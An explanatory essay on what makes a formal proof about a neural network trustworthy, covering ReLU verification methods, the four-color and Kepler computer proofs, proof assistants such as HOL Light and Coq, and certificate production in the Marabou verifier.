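# What should count as a trustworthy proof about a neural network's behavior

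## What a proof about a neural network is

A formal guarantee about a neural network is a mathematical proof that the network behaves in a stated way on a stated set of inputs. One guarantee might establish that an image classifier gives the same label to a photograph and every slightly brighter or darker copy of it. Another might establish that an aircraft's collision-avoidance network never advises "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Computers write nearly all of these proofs, and most are too long for a person to read. Mathematicians have argued over unreadable proofs since 1976, when a computer carried out part of the proof of the four-color theorem. Most of their questions also apply to proofs about neural networks, which raise a few new ones.

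### Networks, tests and proofs

A trained network is a fixed function that takes numbers as input (the brightness of each pixel, say) and outputs numbers (a score for each possible label). The input passes through layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. A very common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs on example data are good enough, after which the weights and constants no longer change.

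Because a neural network is a function, one can prove theorems about it. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, notes that Turing proved a small program correct in 1949, and that proofs about networks still follow his pattern of establishing a fact about each instruction and then combining the facts. Turing proved that his program computed the factorial function. Nobody can similarly prove that a network recognizes cats, because there is no mathematical definition of a cat picture to compare it with. Theorems about networks therefore concern narrower properties, usually of the form "for any input that meets condition P, the output meets condition Q." The formal statement of P and Q is called the specification.

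A very small network is enough to show most of what matters. It has one input x and two ReLUs. One ReLU receives x, the other receives −x, and the network adds their outputs:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The claim is that f(x) is at most 1 for every x between −1 and 1.

To test this claim, one could run the network on a thousand random values of x and look for an output above 1. Finding none is evidence for the claim, but it leaves nearly all of the interval unchecked. Three more ReLUs with large weights are enough to add a spike of height 2 and width two millionths somewhere between −1 and 1, and a thousand random inputs would miss it roughly 999 times in 1,000. Missing the spike hardly matters when estimating an average, but it matters a great deal when the concern is a rare failure. In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Filan suggested that the reason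 to want a proof is that the network might behave really badly on some hard-to-find set of inputs, and Gross, who works on such proofs, agreed.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a given network. As Soltanalian (2026) explains in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, one input that breaks the specification is enough to refute it, while a proof has to rule out violations across a continuous range of inputs. This difference shapes the rules of the annual competition for verifiers, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reported a violation must supply an input that demonstrates it, and the organizers run the network on that input to check. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one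 loses 150. But the rules require no comparable evidence from a verifier that answers "holds", and the organizers do not generally know the right answer beforehand.

### One region or a whole distribution

The most-studied property of networks concerns a small region around a single input. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give a standard form. A network f is robust around an input x̂ if, for every x,

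‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

where ε and δ are small constants and the bars measure distance. The two-ReLU network meets this condition everywhere with δ = ε, because moving x by some amount never moves the output by more than that amount. For an image classifier, the region is typically the set of images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε, and the conclusion is that the label stays the same.

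Researchers now attempt proofs of this kind on fairly large networks. One network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, and its specifications cover changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Transformers, the design behind current language models, are harder to verify, so the team that proposed the competition's vision-transformer benchmark cut its two networks down to two and three layers. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

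A guarantee about inputs close to one photograph doesn't apply to the next photograph. Covering everything a network will meet in use requires an exact description of those inputs, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that in most cases none exists. The usual substitute is a set of small regions around the items in the training data, which may number in the hundreds of millions.

Another option is a guarantee about performance over a whole distribution of inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, aim at theorems of the form

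average score ≥ b

where the average runs over all inputs, weighted by how likely each one is, and b is a bound: a value that the average provably does not fall below. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average is the network's accuracy. Such a theorem takes in every input the distribution covers, which a local one does not. It also permits failures. A network with a proven accuracy of 99% may be wrong on any particular input, and the wrong 1% may be the inputs that matter most. Gross's reply, when Filan raised this, was that his method divides the inputs into groups and bounds the worst case in each, so that one can give the dangerous groups more weight, or demand that no bad input exists at all, without changing the method. The bounds might get much worse, though.

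The two-ReLU network illustrates the difference between average-case and worst-case statements. If every x between −1 and 1 is equally likely, the average output is 1/2. That average does not prove the worst-case claim that the output never exceeds 1.

### Several proofs of one claim

The crudest way to try to prove that claim is to bound each part separately. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. The reasoning is valid and the conclusion is true, but the bound is too weak because the method ignores that both parts depend on the same x and can never be large together. In a starker example from Albarghouthi, x + (−x) is always zero, but for x between 0 and 1 the same method shows only that the sum lies between −1 and 1.

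Splitting into cases gives a tighter bound than the crude method. If x is at least 0, the second ReLU outputs zero and f(x) = x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first ReLU outputs zero and f(x) = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every x, so the claim holds.

Another way is to notice that f is the absolute value function. The proof is then one line: f(x) = |x|, and no number between −1 and 1 is further than 1 from zero. Proving that f(x) = |x| takes the same two cases, but only once, and the identity then gives the largest output on any interval. Between −3 and 2, for example, the largest output is 3.

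Suppose a network adds n such pairs together, each with its own input between −1 and 1, and the claim is that the total is at most n. A procedure that ignores the network's structure would check every combination of input signs, which makes 2^n cases. Because the pairs do not interact, a proof can instead handle each pair separately, with two cases each, for a total of 2n.

| Method | Work for n pairs | Work for 50 pairs | Bound proved for 50 pairs |
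|---|---|---|---|
| Range of each ReLU separately | 2n ranges | 100 | 100 |
| Joint splitting on all signs | 2^n cases | about 1.1 quadrillion | 50 |
| Splitting pair by pair | 2n cases | 100 | 50 |
| Absolute-value identity | 2 cases once, then n uses | 52 | 50 |

Adding up separate bounds is always valid. When blocks of a network have separate inputs, adding them also loses nothing because, as Soltanalian notes, the maximum of the sum equals the sum of the maxima. This can fail when pairs share inputs. For example, suppose three inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the network adds up |x₁ − x₂|, |x₂ − x₃| and |x₁ − x₃|, each of which is again a pair of ReLUs. Each term can reach 1, so the separate bounds add up to 3, but the total never exceeds 2. With many inputs and many such terms, finding the true maximum is the same problem as MaxCut, which asks how to divide the points of a graph into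 two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. No known method solves MaxCut quickly for every graph.

A proof can sometimes avoid both splitting the inputs into cases and understanding what the function is. On the interval from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves exactly 1, which proves the original claim. Verifiers use such lines routinely, but the method has limits. For the three-input sum, it gives a bound of 3 again.

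Most current verifiers therefore combine the two techniques, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). They compute bounds, and where the bounds are too loose, they split on whether a particular ReLU is on or off. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so in practice the tools stop at a time limit and return no answer, as *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) explains. Better engineering will not remove this problem entirely, because verification is already hard for networks with two layers and a single output number, as Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no algorithm settles every such case in time polynomial in the size of the network. Soltanalian showed, under a similar assumption,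 that some hard cases remain hard after a little random noise is added to the weights, so not all of them depend on exact coincidences among the weights. Both results concern worst cases, and neither implies that the networks people train are usually hard to verify.

### Length, tightness and understanding

Proof length here means the work needed to check a proof, not the work needed to find it. Gross was firm in the interview that time spent studying the network does not count. Checking that f is the absolute value takes a moment, even though noticing it might take an afternoon. A bound is tight when it is close to the true value, so for f the bound 2 is loose and the bound 1 is exact. Understanding is harder to measure. In the example, it consists of knowing what each pair computes and that the pairs do not affect each other.

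Gross and colleagues describe two extremes in proving a network's accuracy. One can prove that the accuracy is at least 0% without running the network at all, or find the exact figure by running it on every possible input. The second approach soon becomes impractical, because for a language model each additional token of input (a word or piece of a word) multiplies the number of inputs by the size of the vocabulary. Between these extremes, running a perfectly accurate network on half of the equally likely inputs proves an accuracy of at least 50%. In general, the provable accuracy grows in proportion to the computation until it reaches the true value. Gross and colleagues aim to prove more with the same computation by finding compact proofs, which take much less computation to check than running the network on every input. They look for these proofs by working out what algorithm the network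 has learned. The straight-line proof above is a reason for some caution about the link between compact proofs and understanding, since it is short and exact but requires no understanding of the algorithm.

### What a guarantee has to answer

A formal proof is a proof in which every step follows a fixed rule that a computer can check. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, remarks that formal proofs tend to suffer from too much detail, whereas human proofs have gaps. A certificate is data that lets a simple program confirm a result without repeating the search that found it. For the claim that f exceeds 0.9 somewhere, the number x = 0.95 is a certificate. For the claim that f never exceeds 1, a certificate could be a list of the two cases with the inequality that settles each. The checker is the program that reads a proof or certificate and accepts or rejects it. The trusted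 base is everything that must be correct for the conclusion to hold but that nobody has proved correct, which normally includes the checker and the computer it runs on. A proof is surveyable if a person can read it through and take it in as a whole, which is possible for the two-case proof but not for one with a quadrillion cases. Paulson notes that only some formal proofs are surveyable.

*How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) divides the problem of believing a formal proof into two questions: whether it is a derivation in the stated formal system, and whether it proves the claimed theorem. For a proof about a neural network, it helps to ask five questions.

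1. Is the statement the right one? A flawless proof about x between −1 and 1 is little use if the running system will receive x = 4. Albarghouthi is among those who argue that specification is harder than verification. For the aircraft network, the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software had to write the properties themselves, and Albarghouthi doubts that even a domain expert would cover every corner case.

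2. Does the derivation hold? Every step has to follow, including the ones nobody looks at. A proof that split the example into x above 0 and x below 0 would have left out x = 0. Here the omission is harmless. In a proof with millions of cases, a similar gap could contain the one input that breaks the claim.

3. Is the checker sound, meaning that it never accepts a false statement? Checkers are programs, and programs have bugs. Pollack proposed having proofs checked independently, which helps to the extent that the checkers do not share the same mistake.

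4. Is the object in the proof the system that runs? The proof that f(x) = |x| concerns exact real numbers, and computers round. Cordeiro and colleagues point to this mismatch, and also to the fact that verifiers work on a translation of the network into a standard file format that has no formal semantics of its own. Rounding troubles even the competition's counterexamples: Ladner and colleagues concede that an input extremely close to the boundary may count as a violation or not depending on numerical details of the run.

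5. Does anyone understand why the result is true? Pollack started from the position that belief requires some personal experience of understanding. A joint split over 50 pairs would establish the bound and leave its reader no wiser about the network. An engineer who only needs the bound may not mind. One who plans to retrain the network next month has more reason to, because new weights make the old list of cases worthless, while an explanation of what the pairs compute may still apply.

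## Four colors and the Kepler conjecture: proofs too long for a person to check

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color the countries of any flat map so that neighboring countries always differ. (Countries that touch only at a point do not count as neighbors.) Part of their proof consisted of calculations that took about 1,200 hours of computer time, so mathematicians had to decide how to judge a proof that nobody could read in full.

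### How the four-color proof works

Francis Guthrie noticed in 1852 that four colors were enough for the counties of England, and asked whether the same holds for every map. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and no one found the mistake in it for eleven years. Appel and Haken kept Kempe's plan, which *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) describes in detail. The plan is to suppose that some maps need five colors, take one with as few countries as possible, and show that it cannot exist. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at every meeting point.

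A configuration is a small group of adjoining countries. It is reducible if every four-coloring of the rest of the map extends to it, perhaps after swapping some colors. The smallest map that needs five colors cannot contain a reducible configuration, because removing the configuration would leave a smaller map that has a four-coloring, and that coloring would extend to the whole map. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. An unavoidable set of reducible configurations therefore proves the four-color theorem.

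Kempe's unavoidable set had only four members: countries with two, three, four and five borders. A country with three borders is easily reducible, because its neighbors use at most three colors and leave one free. Kempe's argument for five borders used two color swaps at once, but one can spoil the other, so later mathematicians had to replace the country with five borders with larger configurations.

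Heinrich Heesch invented a method called discharging to show that a set of configurations is unavoidable. Each country with k borders starts with a charge of 6 − k, and a formula of Euler's implies that the charges on the whole map add up to 12. Fixed rules then move charge between neighboring countries without changing the total. Suppose that a map contains none of the configurations in the set. If the rules would leave every country on it with a charge of zero or less, the total could not be 12, so no such map exists.

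Paul Wernicke showed in 1904 that if every country has at least five borders, some pentagon must touch another pentagon or a hexagon. The result can be proved with a single rule, that each pentagon gives a fifth of its charge to each of its five neighbors. Suppose no pentagon touches another pentagon or a hexagon. Then every pentagon's neighbors have at least seven borders. Each pentagon starts with charge 1, so it gives each neighbor 1/5. A seven-sided country starts at −1, so it could become positive only with six or more pentagons around it, and two of those would touch. Countries with more sides start lower and stay negative. No country ends with a positive charge, which contradicts the total of 12.

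A person can follow that proof in a few minutes. Appel and Haken needed 487 discharging rules, which they applied by hand to about 10,000 neighborhoods of countries.

Appel and Haken used a computer to test whether configurations were reducible. The smallest interesting case is a diamond of four pentagons, which George Birkhoff showed to be reducible in 1913. Six countries surround the diamond, and there are 31 essentially different ways to color them. Sixteen of these extend to the diamond directly, and the rest do so after color swaps. With fourteen surrounding countries, the most that Appel and Haken allowed, there are 199,291 colorings. They estimated that a person working 40 hours a week would need about five years to check the computer's output for one of the harder configurations. The first version of their proof had 1,936 configurations, and the version published in 1977 had 1,482.

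The part done by hand was not reassuring either. Appel's daughter Laurel went through 700 pages of it and found about 800 mistakes. Most were typing errors, and she corrected all but fifty herself. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, repeat Appel's account of an early public talk on the proof, where people over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, and people under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculation was correct.

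The younger group had a point. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998), Thomas reported that, as far as he knew, nobody had independently verified all of even the part that was supposed to be checkable by hand. The most thorough attempt, a master's thesis by Ulrich Schmidt, covered about 40% of the discharging half. Thomas and three colleagues tried to check the proof, soon gave up, and wrote their own using the same approach, with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. They used a computer for both halves because they trusted it more than hand-checking for arguments of this length.

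### Is it a proof?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four-color theorem requires changing what "proof" means. Secco and Pereira reconstruct his argument roughly as follows.

1. Proofs are convincing, surveyable and formalizable.
2. The four-color proof is convincing and formalizable, but it is not surveyable, because nobody could verify the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
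3. Confidence in the machine fills the gap, and that confidence rests on observed facts about how computers behave. Running the program is therefore a kind of experiment.
4. So mathematicians know the theorem a posteriori, meaning partly from experience, and no longer by reasoning alone. Either it is not a theorem in the traditional sense or the concept of proof has changed.

Tymoczko also offered an analogy, recounted in *The four-color theorem and its consequences for the philosophy of mathematics* (Bondecka-Krzykowska, 2004). In it, mathematicians on Mars have a colleague called Simon, a genius who sometimes announces that he has verified a lemma. The others take his word for it and publish theorems that depend on "Simon says." Tymoczko thought mathematicians on Earth were treating the computer the same way.

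Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko used "surveyable" in two senses, sometimes for taking in the proof as a whole and sometimes for checking it step by step. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler, who calls a proof globally surveyable if we can see that its steps would be enough to prove the theorem, and locally surveyable if we can check each step. The four-color proof has a good deal of global surveyability, since its plan fits on a page, but it lacks local surveyability, which is the only kind that matters for step 2.

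Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician's complicated argument does not become a new kind of proof because one person cannot follow it, and Teller saw no reason to treat an argument produced by a computer differently. He took worries about mistakes to concern whether the proof is correct. Womack (1993), in *The Crucial Role of Proof*, defends a similar position and adds that formalizability and surveyability often conflict. Writing out every step makes an argument easier to check mechanically but much harder to read.

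Teller's reply defeats the claim that the concept of proof has to change, but it is weaker against step 3. Even if a proof can be correct whether or not anyone can follow it, mathematicians in 1976 still had to decide whether Appel and Haken had found a correct one. Part of their evidence was that a program had run on a particular computer and printed a particular result.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that evidence of this kind is partly empirical but denied that it was new. They argued that calculation has empirical aspects whether a person or a machine does it, and that proofs have always included calculations. This seems right, and the 800 mistakes Laurel Appel found illustrate it well. But Detlefsen and Luker thereby conceded most of what Tymoczko wanted in step 3, and disputed only whether anything changed in 1976.

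Swart (1980), who had been close to proving the theorem himself, argued that it is reasonable to call all mathematical truths a priori, however people arrive at them. He also proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem. Part of his disagreement with Tymoczko may be only about what "a priori" means. Bondecka-Krzykowska distinguishes two meanings: true in every possible world, and knowable without sense experience. The four-color theorem is a priori in the first sense regardless of who or what checks it, but Tymoczko's argument concerns the second.

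Tyler Burge compared relying on a machine with relying on testimony. The comparison has some force, since most people who use a published theorem have never checked its proof, and nobody considers that an experiment. But a general right to rely on computers is little help to someone who wonders whether a particular program has a bug, because that person needs a reason to trust that program specifically.

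The usual objection to the Simon analogy is that there are several kinds of reason to trust a computer's result. As Bondecka-Krzykowska notes, people can inspect the program, run it on different machines, or write another program for the same problem and compare the results. A second program written by other people is a better check than rerunning the first, because it can reveal programmer mistakes. Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof* that these are the most common cause of computer error, and that running the same code again on the same input cannot reveal them.

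Dag Prawitz's position, as Secco and Pereira describe it, probably holds up best. Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that a theorem established only by a large computation is known a posteriori, but he denied that this makes it less certain. A computer's report that it has found a proof may deserve more trust than a person's. This conclusion is useful for proofs about neural networks because an engineer cares much more about how likely a guarantee is to be wrong than about whether it is a priori.

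Some of the dissatisfaction with the four-color proof was about understanding rather than error. William Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, thought the controversy had little to do with doubt, and preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding. Ian Stewart, whom Wilson quotes, complained that the answer "appears as a kind of monstrous coincidence", because the proof exhibits an unavoidable set of reducible configurations without explaining why there should be one. Swart replied that if this proof does not explain its result, then no proof by exhaustive cases does, which may well be true but hardly defends the proof as an explanation.

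### The Kepler conjecture and its referees

The next famous case, the Kepler conjecture, tested the limits of ordinary refereeing. In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid used for stacking cannonballs, which fills π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998 that included long computer calculations. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that twelve referees worked on it for years, until they were exhausted and quit. The full proof did not appear until 2006.

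*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) quotes an account of the refereeing, which says that the referees checked many specific assertions in detail and found them essentially correct in every case. They had "a strong degree of conviction" that the approach was right, but they did not certify the whole proof. Their checks could have missed a single false assertion, just as testing a network on sampled inputs can miss an input on which it fails.

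Hales responded by starting the Flyspeck project to write a formal proof and so bypass the referees. He announced it in 2003, and a large international group finished it in 2014, after about 20 work-years. They produced about 500,000 lines of proof scripts, mostly for the proof assistant HOL Light.

The group rebuilt the 1998 proof around a different way of dividing up space, so Hales and colleagues say they cannot vouch for the original. They corrected hundreds of small errors and a more serious one in the most technically difficult part of the original text. They also found a bug in a program that listed possible counterexamples. By luck, the bug had not affected the 1998 output, but it caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two cases.

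### Certifying the calculations

The Kepler proof first reduces an infinite packing to a few balls around one central ball, then represents each possible arrangement of those balls as a graph. A computer search lists every graph that a counterexample could have, 18,762 in the final version, and further calculations rule them out one at a time. Those calculations use linear programs and interval arithmetic, which neural network verifiers also depend on.

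A linear program asks for the best value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. For Kepler, the group only needed to know whether the inequalities had any solution at all. Most of the original constraints were nonlinear, so they first had to be loosened. Hales and colleagues give a small example:

x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2

If y stands for x², then x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4, which is impossible. The new system is looser than the original because it ignores most of the connection between x and y, so any solution to the original would also solve it. Since the looser system has no solution, neither does the original. The straight lines that verifiers draw above a ReLU loosen a network in the same way.

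For about half of the graphs, the loosened system does have a solution, which leaves open whether the original system has one. The proof then splits into cases, with some variable above a constant in one and below it in the other, much as a verifier splits a ReLU into on and off. In the end there were 43,078 linear programs.

Showing that a linear program has no solution takes surprisingly little. Here is a simplified version of another example from Hales and colleagues:

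x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15

x + y ≤ 6

x ≥ 5, y ≥ 0

Multiply the first inequality by 0.704 and add the second. The result is

1.704x + 0.00032y ≤ 8.2176

But x is at least 5 and y is at least 0, so the left side is at least 8.52, and the inequalities contradict each other. The certificate is the list of multipliers. It takes a solver to find them, but only multiplication and addition to check them. Such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution.

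In Flyspeck, an ordinary linear programming solver produced approximate multipliers. A second program adjusted them so that the variables canceled exactly, and HOL Light did the sums in whole numbers. Neither the solver nor the adjusting program had to be correct, because if either made a mistake, the sums would fail to produce a contradiction and HOL Light would prove nothing. Checking all 43,078 linear programs took about 15 hours.

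The other tool, interval arithmetic, replaces each number with a range certain to contain it, such as 3.14 to 3.15 for π, and rounds outward at every step. Suppose the claim is that x − arctan(x) is positive for every x between 1 and 2. Bounding the two terms separately, as in the crude bound on the two-ReLU network, gives a range from −0.11 to 1.22, which is too loose to prove the claim.

One could cut the interval into smaller pieces, but for functions of several variables the number of pieces becomes enormous. Flyspeck instead used the function's slope and curvature. At the midpoint, 1.5, the value is at least 0.517. The slope there is at most 0.693 and the curvature anywhere in the interval is at most 0.5 in size. Moving up to 0.5 from the midpoint can therefore change the value by at most

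0.693 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.5² ≈ 0.409

That leaves a value of at least 0.108 across the whole interval, so the claim holds without any cutting.

The Kepler proof needs nearly a thousand inequalities of this general kind, in up to six variables. Even with the better method, the group had to cut them into more than 23,000 pieces. An ordinary program searched for the cuts, and HOL Light then proved each piece using its own arithmetic instead of the processor's floating-point operations. The formal calculation took about 5,000 processor-hours, compared with about 10 hours for the informal one, which Hales had tuned for speed. A second run of the formal calculation on other machines gave identical results.

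Certificates help less here than with the linear programs. A certificate can record where to cut, so the checker doesn't have to search for the cuts, but it still has to work through every piece.

### Moving the question to a small checker and a readable statement

Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, had meanwhile dealt with the four-color theorem. In 2000 he and his collaborators set out to prove that part of the program behind the 633-configuration proof was correct. They succeeded, but then realized that they also needed to know whether the program's specification was correct. The specification was full of technical terms about rings and configurations, so it was not much easier to judge than the code.

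They solved this by formalizing the entire theorem in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq). Gonthier dates the result to 2005 and Wilson to September 2004. The formal proof is about 60,000 lines long. This made the program's specification an intermediate step inside the proof, and Coq would have rejected the proof if that step had not led to the conclusion. People still had to read the statement that four colors are enough for any flat map, along with the definitions of "map" and "four-colorable", which require only basic topology.

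Before this, a skeptic had to worry about individual configurations, some of which had nearly 20 million cases each. Afterward, the skeptic could ask two much smaller questions, whether Coq's checker is sound and whether the final statement means what it seems to mean. Tymoczko's empirical element remains, since Gonthier himself says that the evidence for the checker is empirical and comes from running it on many different inputs. But that evidence includes every proof people have put through the checker, whereas a program written for one theorem is supported only by its own few runs.

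The Flyspeck group took similar trouble with their statement. The formal version says that for every packing there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of ball centers within distance r of the origin is at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

where the balls have radius 1. As r grows, the second term becomes negligible next to the first, and the bound on density follows. Hales and colleagues avoided any mention of volume so that readers would have fewer definitions to check. They also proved a separate theorem confirming that their definitions of π, square roots, distance and so on have the expected properties.

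A proof can be unreadable even when its statement is readable, and formalization only partly answers Stewart's complaint. Gonthier reports that writing out every step forced his team to look for symmetries and simplifications, and that they found some new mathematics about maps along the way. This still doesn't explain why a suitable unavoidable set should exist. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, go further, arguing that being formalizable is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. Their claim seems too strong for a network guarantee if the only aim is to rule out a failure, though it fits Thurston's view of what mathematicians want.

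The case for trusting the checker rests on the de Bruijn criterion, named after N. G. de Bruijn, who created the early proof assistant Automath. A proof assistant meets the criterion if a small, independent program can check the proofs it produces. The program should be small enough for a skeptic to read or even rewrite, and independent so that it does not share the mistakes of the software that found the proof. The rest of the proof assistant can then be complicated and unreliable without making a checked proof less trustworthy.

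In HOL Light, only the kernel can accept a proof and create a theorem. It has a few hundred lines of code, ten basic rules of inference and three axioms. As long as the kernel is sound, any mistake in the 500,000 lines of Flyspeck scripts will make a script fail rather than prove something false. However, people have found faults in some kernels.

To check the proof independently, the Flyspeck group recorded the basic steps of the main argument and replayed them in another system, HOL Zero. The replay took about 40 minutes, compared with five hours for the original scripts, because the recording left out all the searching. The recorded argument assumes the results of the three big calculations, so the HOL Zero check does not cover them.

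The calculations also enlarge the trusted base. The list of graphs came from Isabelle, a different proof assistant. Somebody translated the statement of that result by hand into HOL Light, which accepted it without proof. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project. The inequalities came from many separate runs, and a specially modified version of HOL Light combined them. Mark Adams, who audited the project, argued that an auditor should check such places as if someone were trying to cheat, instead of arguing that an innocent error is unlikely.

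The group left the graphs in Isabelle because Isabelle can translate a calculation into an ordinary program, run it, and accept the answer as a theorem, so the whole enumeration takes a few hours. HOL Light's kernel does not allow this, and later experiments suggested that redoing the enumeration by HOL Light's basic rules would take about 3,000 hours. Gonthier's proof depended on a similar shortcut in Coq. His team proved once that their program for testing reducibility was correct, and Coq then ran it on each configuration without recording the individual steps. Such shortcuts make very large case checks practical, but anyone who relies on the result also has to trust the software that runs the calculation.

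## Marabou: certificates for what a network verifier claims

Marabou is a verifier that looks for inputs on which a neural network breaks a property. When it finds one, it returns "yes" and the input, which anyone can check by running it through the network. When it returns "no", the property holds for every input in the stated range, provided Marabou made no mistake. Until 2022, users had to trust that a "no" was correct. Marabou can now produce a certificate for it, using the same kind of multipliers that ruled out the linear programs in the Kepler proof.

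Trusting a verifier's answer was risky, because verifiers have bugs and do huge numbers of calculations with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues describe two examples from the 2026 verification competition. A last-minute bug made one verifier, Agate, return invalid counterexamples. The organizers caught the bug by checking the counterexamples, and Agate's score suffered. A similar bug in the code that answers "holds" could easily have gone unnoticed unless another verifier found a counterexample. Another entrant, SobolBox, sometimes answers "holds" after only sampling inputs and searching near the most extreme outputs. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

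A mature verifier is a complex library that runs on several platforms, and Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, considers proving one correct close to infeasible. The alternative, as with proof assistants, is to check each of the verifier's answers with a separate, much simpler program.

### How the search works

The two-ReLU network from earlier has output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). To prove that y stays below 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1, Marabou searches for a counterexample, an x in that range for which y is at least 1.5. In the search below, p is the output of the first ReLU and q is the output of the second.

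1. Set the ReLUs aside and keep only the linear facts about them: p and q lie between 0 and 1, p is at least x, q is at least −x, and y = p + q. Together with the limits on x and y, these facts form a linear program. If it has no solution, the answer is already "no".

2. If there is a solution, compare it with the real ReLUs. Here the solver might return x = 0 and p = q = 0.75, which makes y = 1.5. But ReLU(0) is 0, so this is not a real counterexample. If every ReLU had matched, Marabou would have answered "yes".

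3. Pick a ReLU and split on whether it is on or off. If the first ReLU is on, then x ≥ 0 and p = x. If it is off, then x ≤ 0 and p = 0. Either way, the ReLU has become linear.

4. Repeat these steps in each branch until one branch yields a real counterexample or every branch is contradictory.

The branches form a tree, and in the worst case the number of leaves doubles with every ReLU. Verifiers therefore split as rarely as they can and try to deduce tighter bounds instead. In the branch where x is at least 0, the second ReLU receives −x, which cannot be positive, so q = 0 and the verifier does not need to split on that ReLU.

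### A contradiction at every leaf

With p = x and q = 0, the output in this branch is simply x. The branch therefore requires both x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 1.5. Written the same way round, these are

−x ≥ −1

x ≥ 1.5

and adding them gives 0 ≥ 0.5, which is false. No input in this branch breaks the property. The other branch, where x is at most 0, works the same way with −x in place of x.

In a network with hundreds of ReLUs, the contradiction is much harder to see, but Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist, as it did in the Kepler proof. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) adapts the lemma to the way Marabou stores its constraints, as a list of equations plus a lower and an upper bound for each variable. The certificate for a leaf is a vector with one weight per equation.

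For the branch above, two equations are enough:

x − p = 0

p + q − y = 0

The vector is (1, 1), so the checker adds the two equations and gets x + q − y = 0. Since x is at most 1, q is at most 0 and y is at least 1.5, the left side is at most −0.5 and cannot equal 0.

The full certificate is a tree that mirrors the search. Each internal node records a split, and each leaf holds a vector. The checker first confirms that the constraints at the root match the original question. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the on and off cases of a ReLU in the network, and updates the bounds. At each leaf, it multiplies, adds and checks the sign of the result. It never has to solve a linear program or decide where to split, and its arithmetic involves no division, which makes it less prone to numerical problems.

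In the example, q = 0 follows from how a ReLU behaves, so no weighted sum of the equations shows it. Isac and colleagues record such a step as a lemma, which contains a vector proving that the ReLU's input is never positive and the name of the rule that turns this into a bound on the output. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

Marabou may tighten bounds many thousands of times in one run, and storing a separate proof for each change would use too much memory. For bounds that follow from the equations alone, Marabou keeps only two vectors per variable, one justifying the current lower bound and one the current upper bound, and overwrites a vector whenever its bound improves. Lemmas cannot be stored this way, so they accumulate.

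### The aircraft networks

Isac and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its input is five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and its output selects one of five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". The oldest benchmark for network verifiers uses these networks.

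Checking four properties on each network produced 180 questions, and Marabou returned "no" for 113 of them. The certificates for those answers had more than 1.46 million leaves, an average of about 13,000 each. Producing them added 5.7% to the running time, and checking a certificate usually took considerably less time than finding the answer. Isac and colleagues had to turn off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs of their steps. Some of those parts exist to make it faster, and the 5.7% does not include any resulting slowdown. They left preprocessing on, but the certificates do not cover it because it simplifies the question before the certificate begins.

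The checker rejected only 77 leaves, about one in 19,000, but this left 16 of the 113 answers without a complete certificate. Most of the 16 had only a few rejected leaves, but one had many, perhaps because its equations contained very small coefficients.

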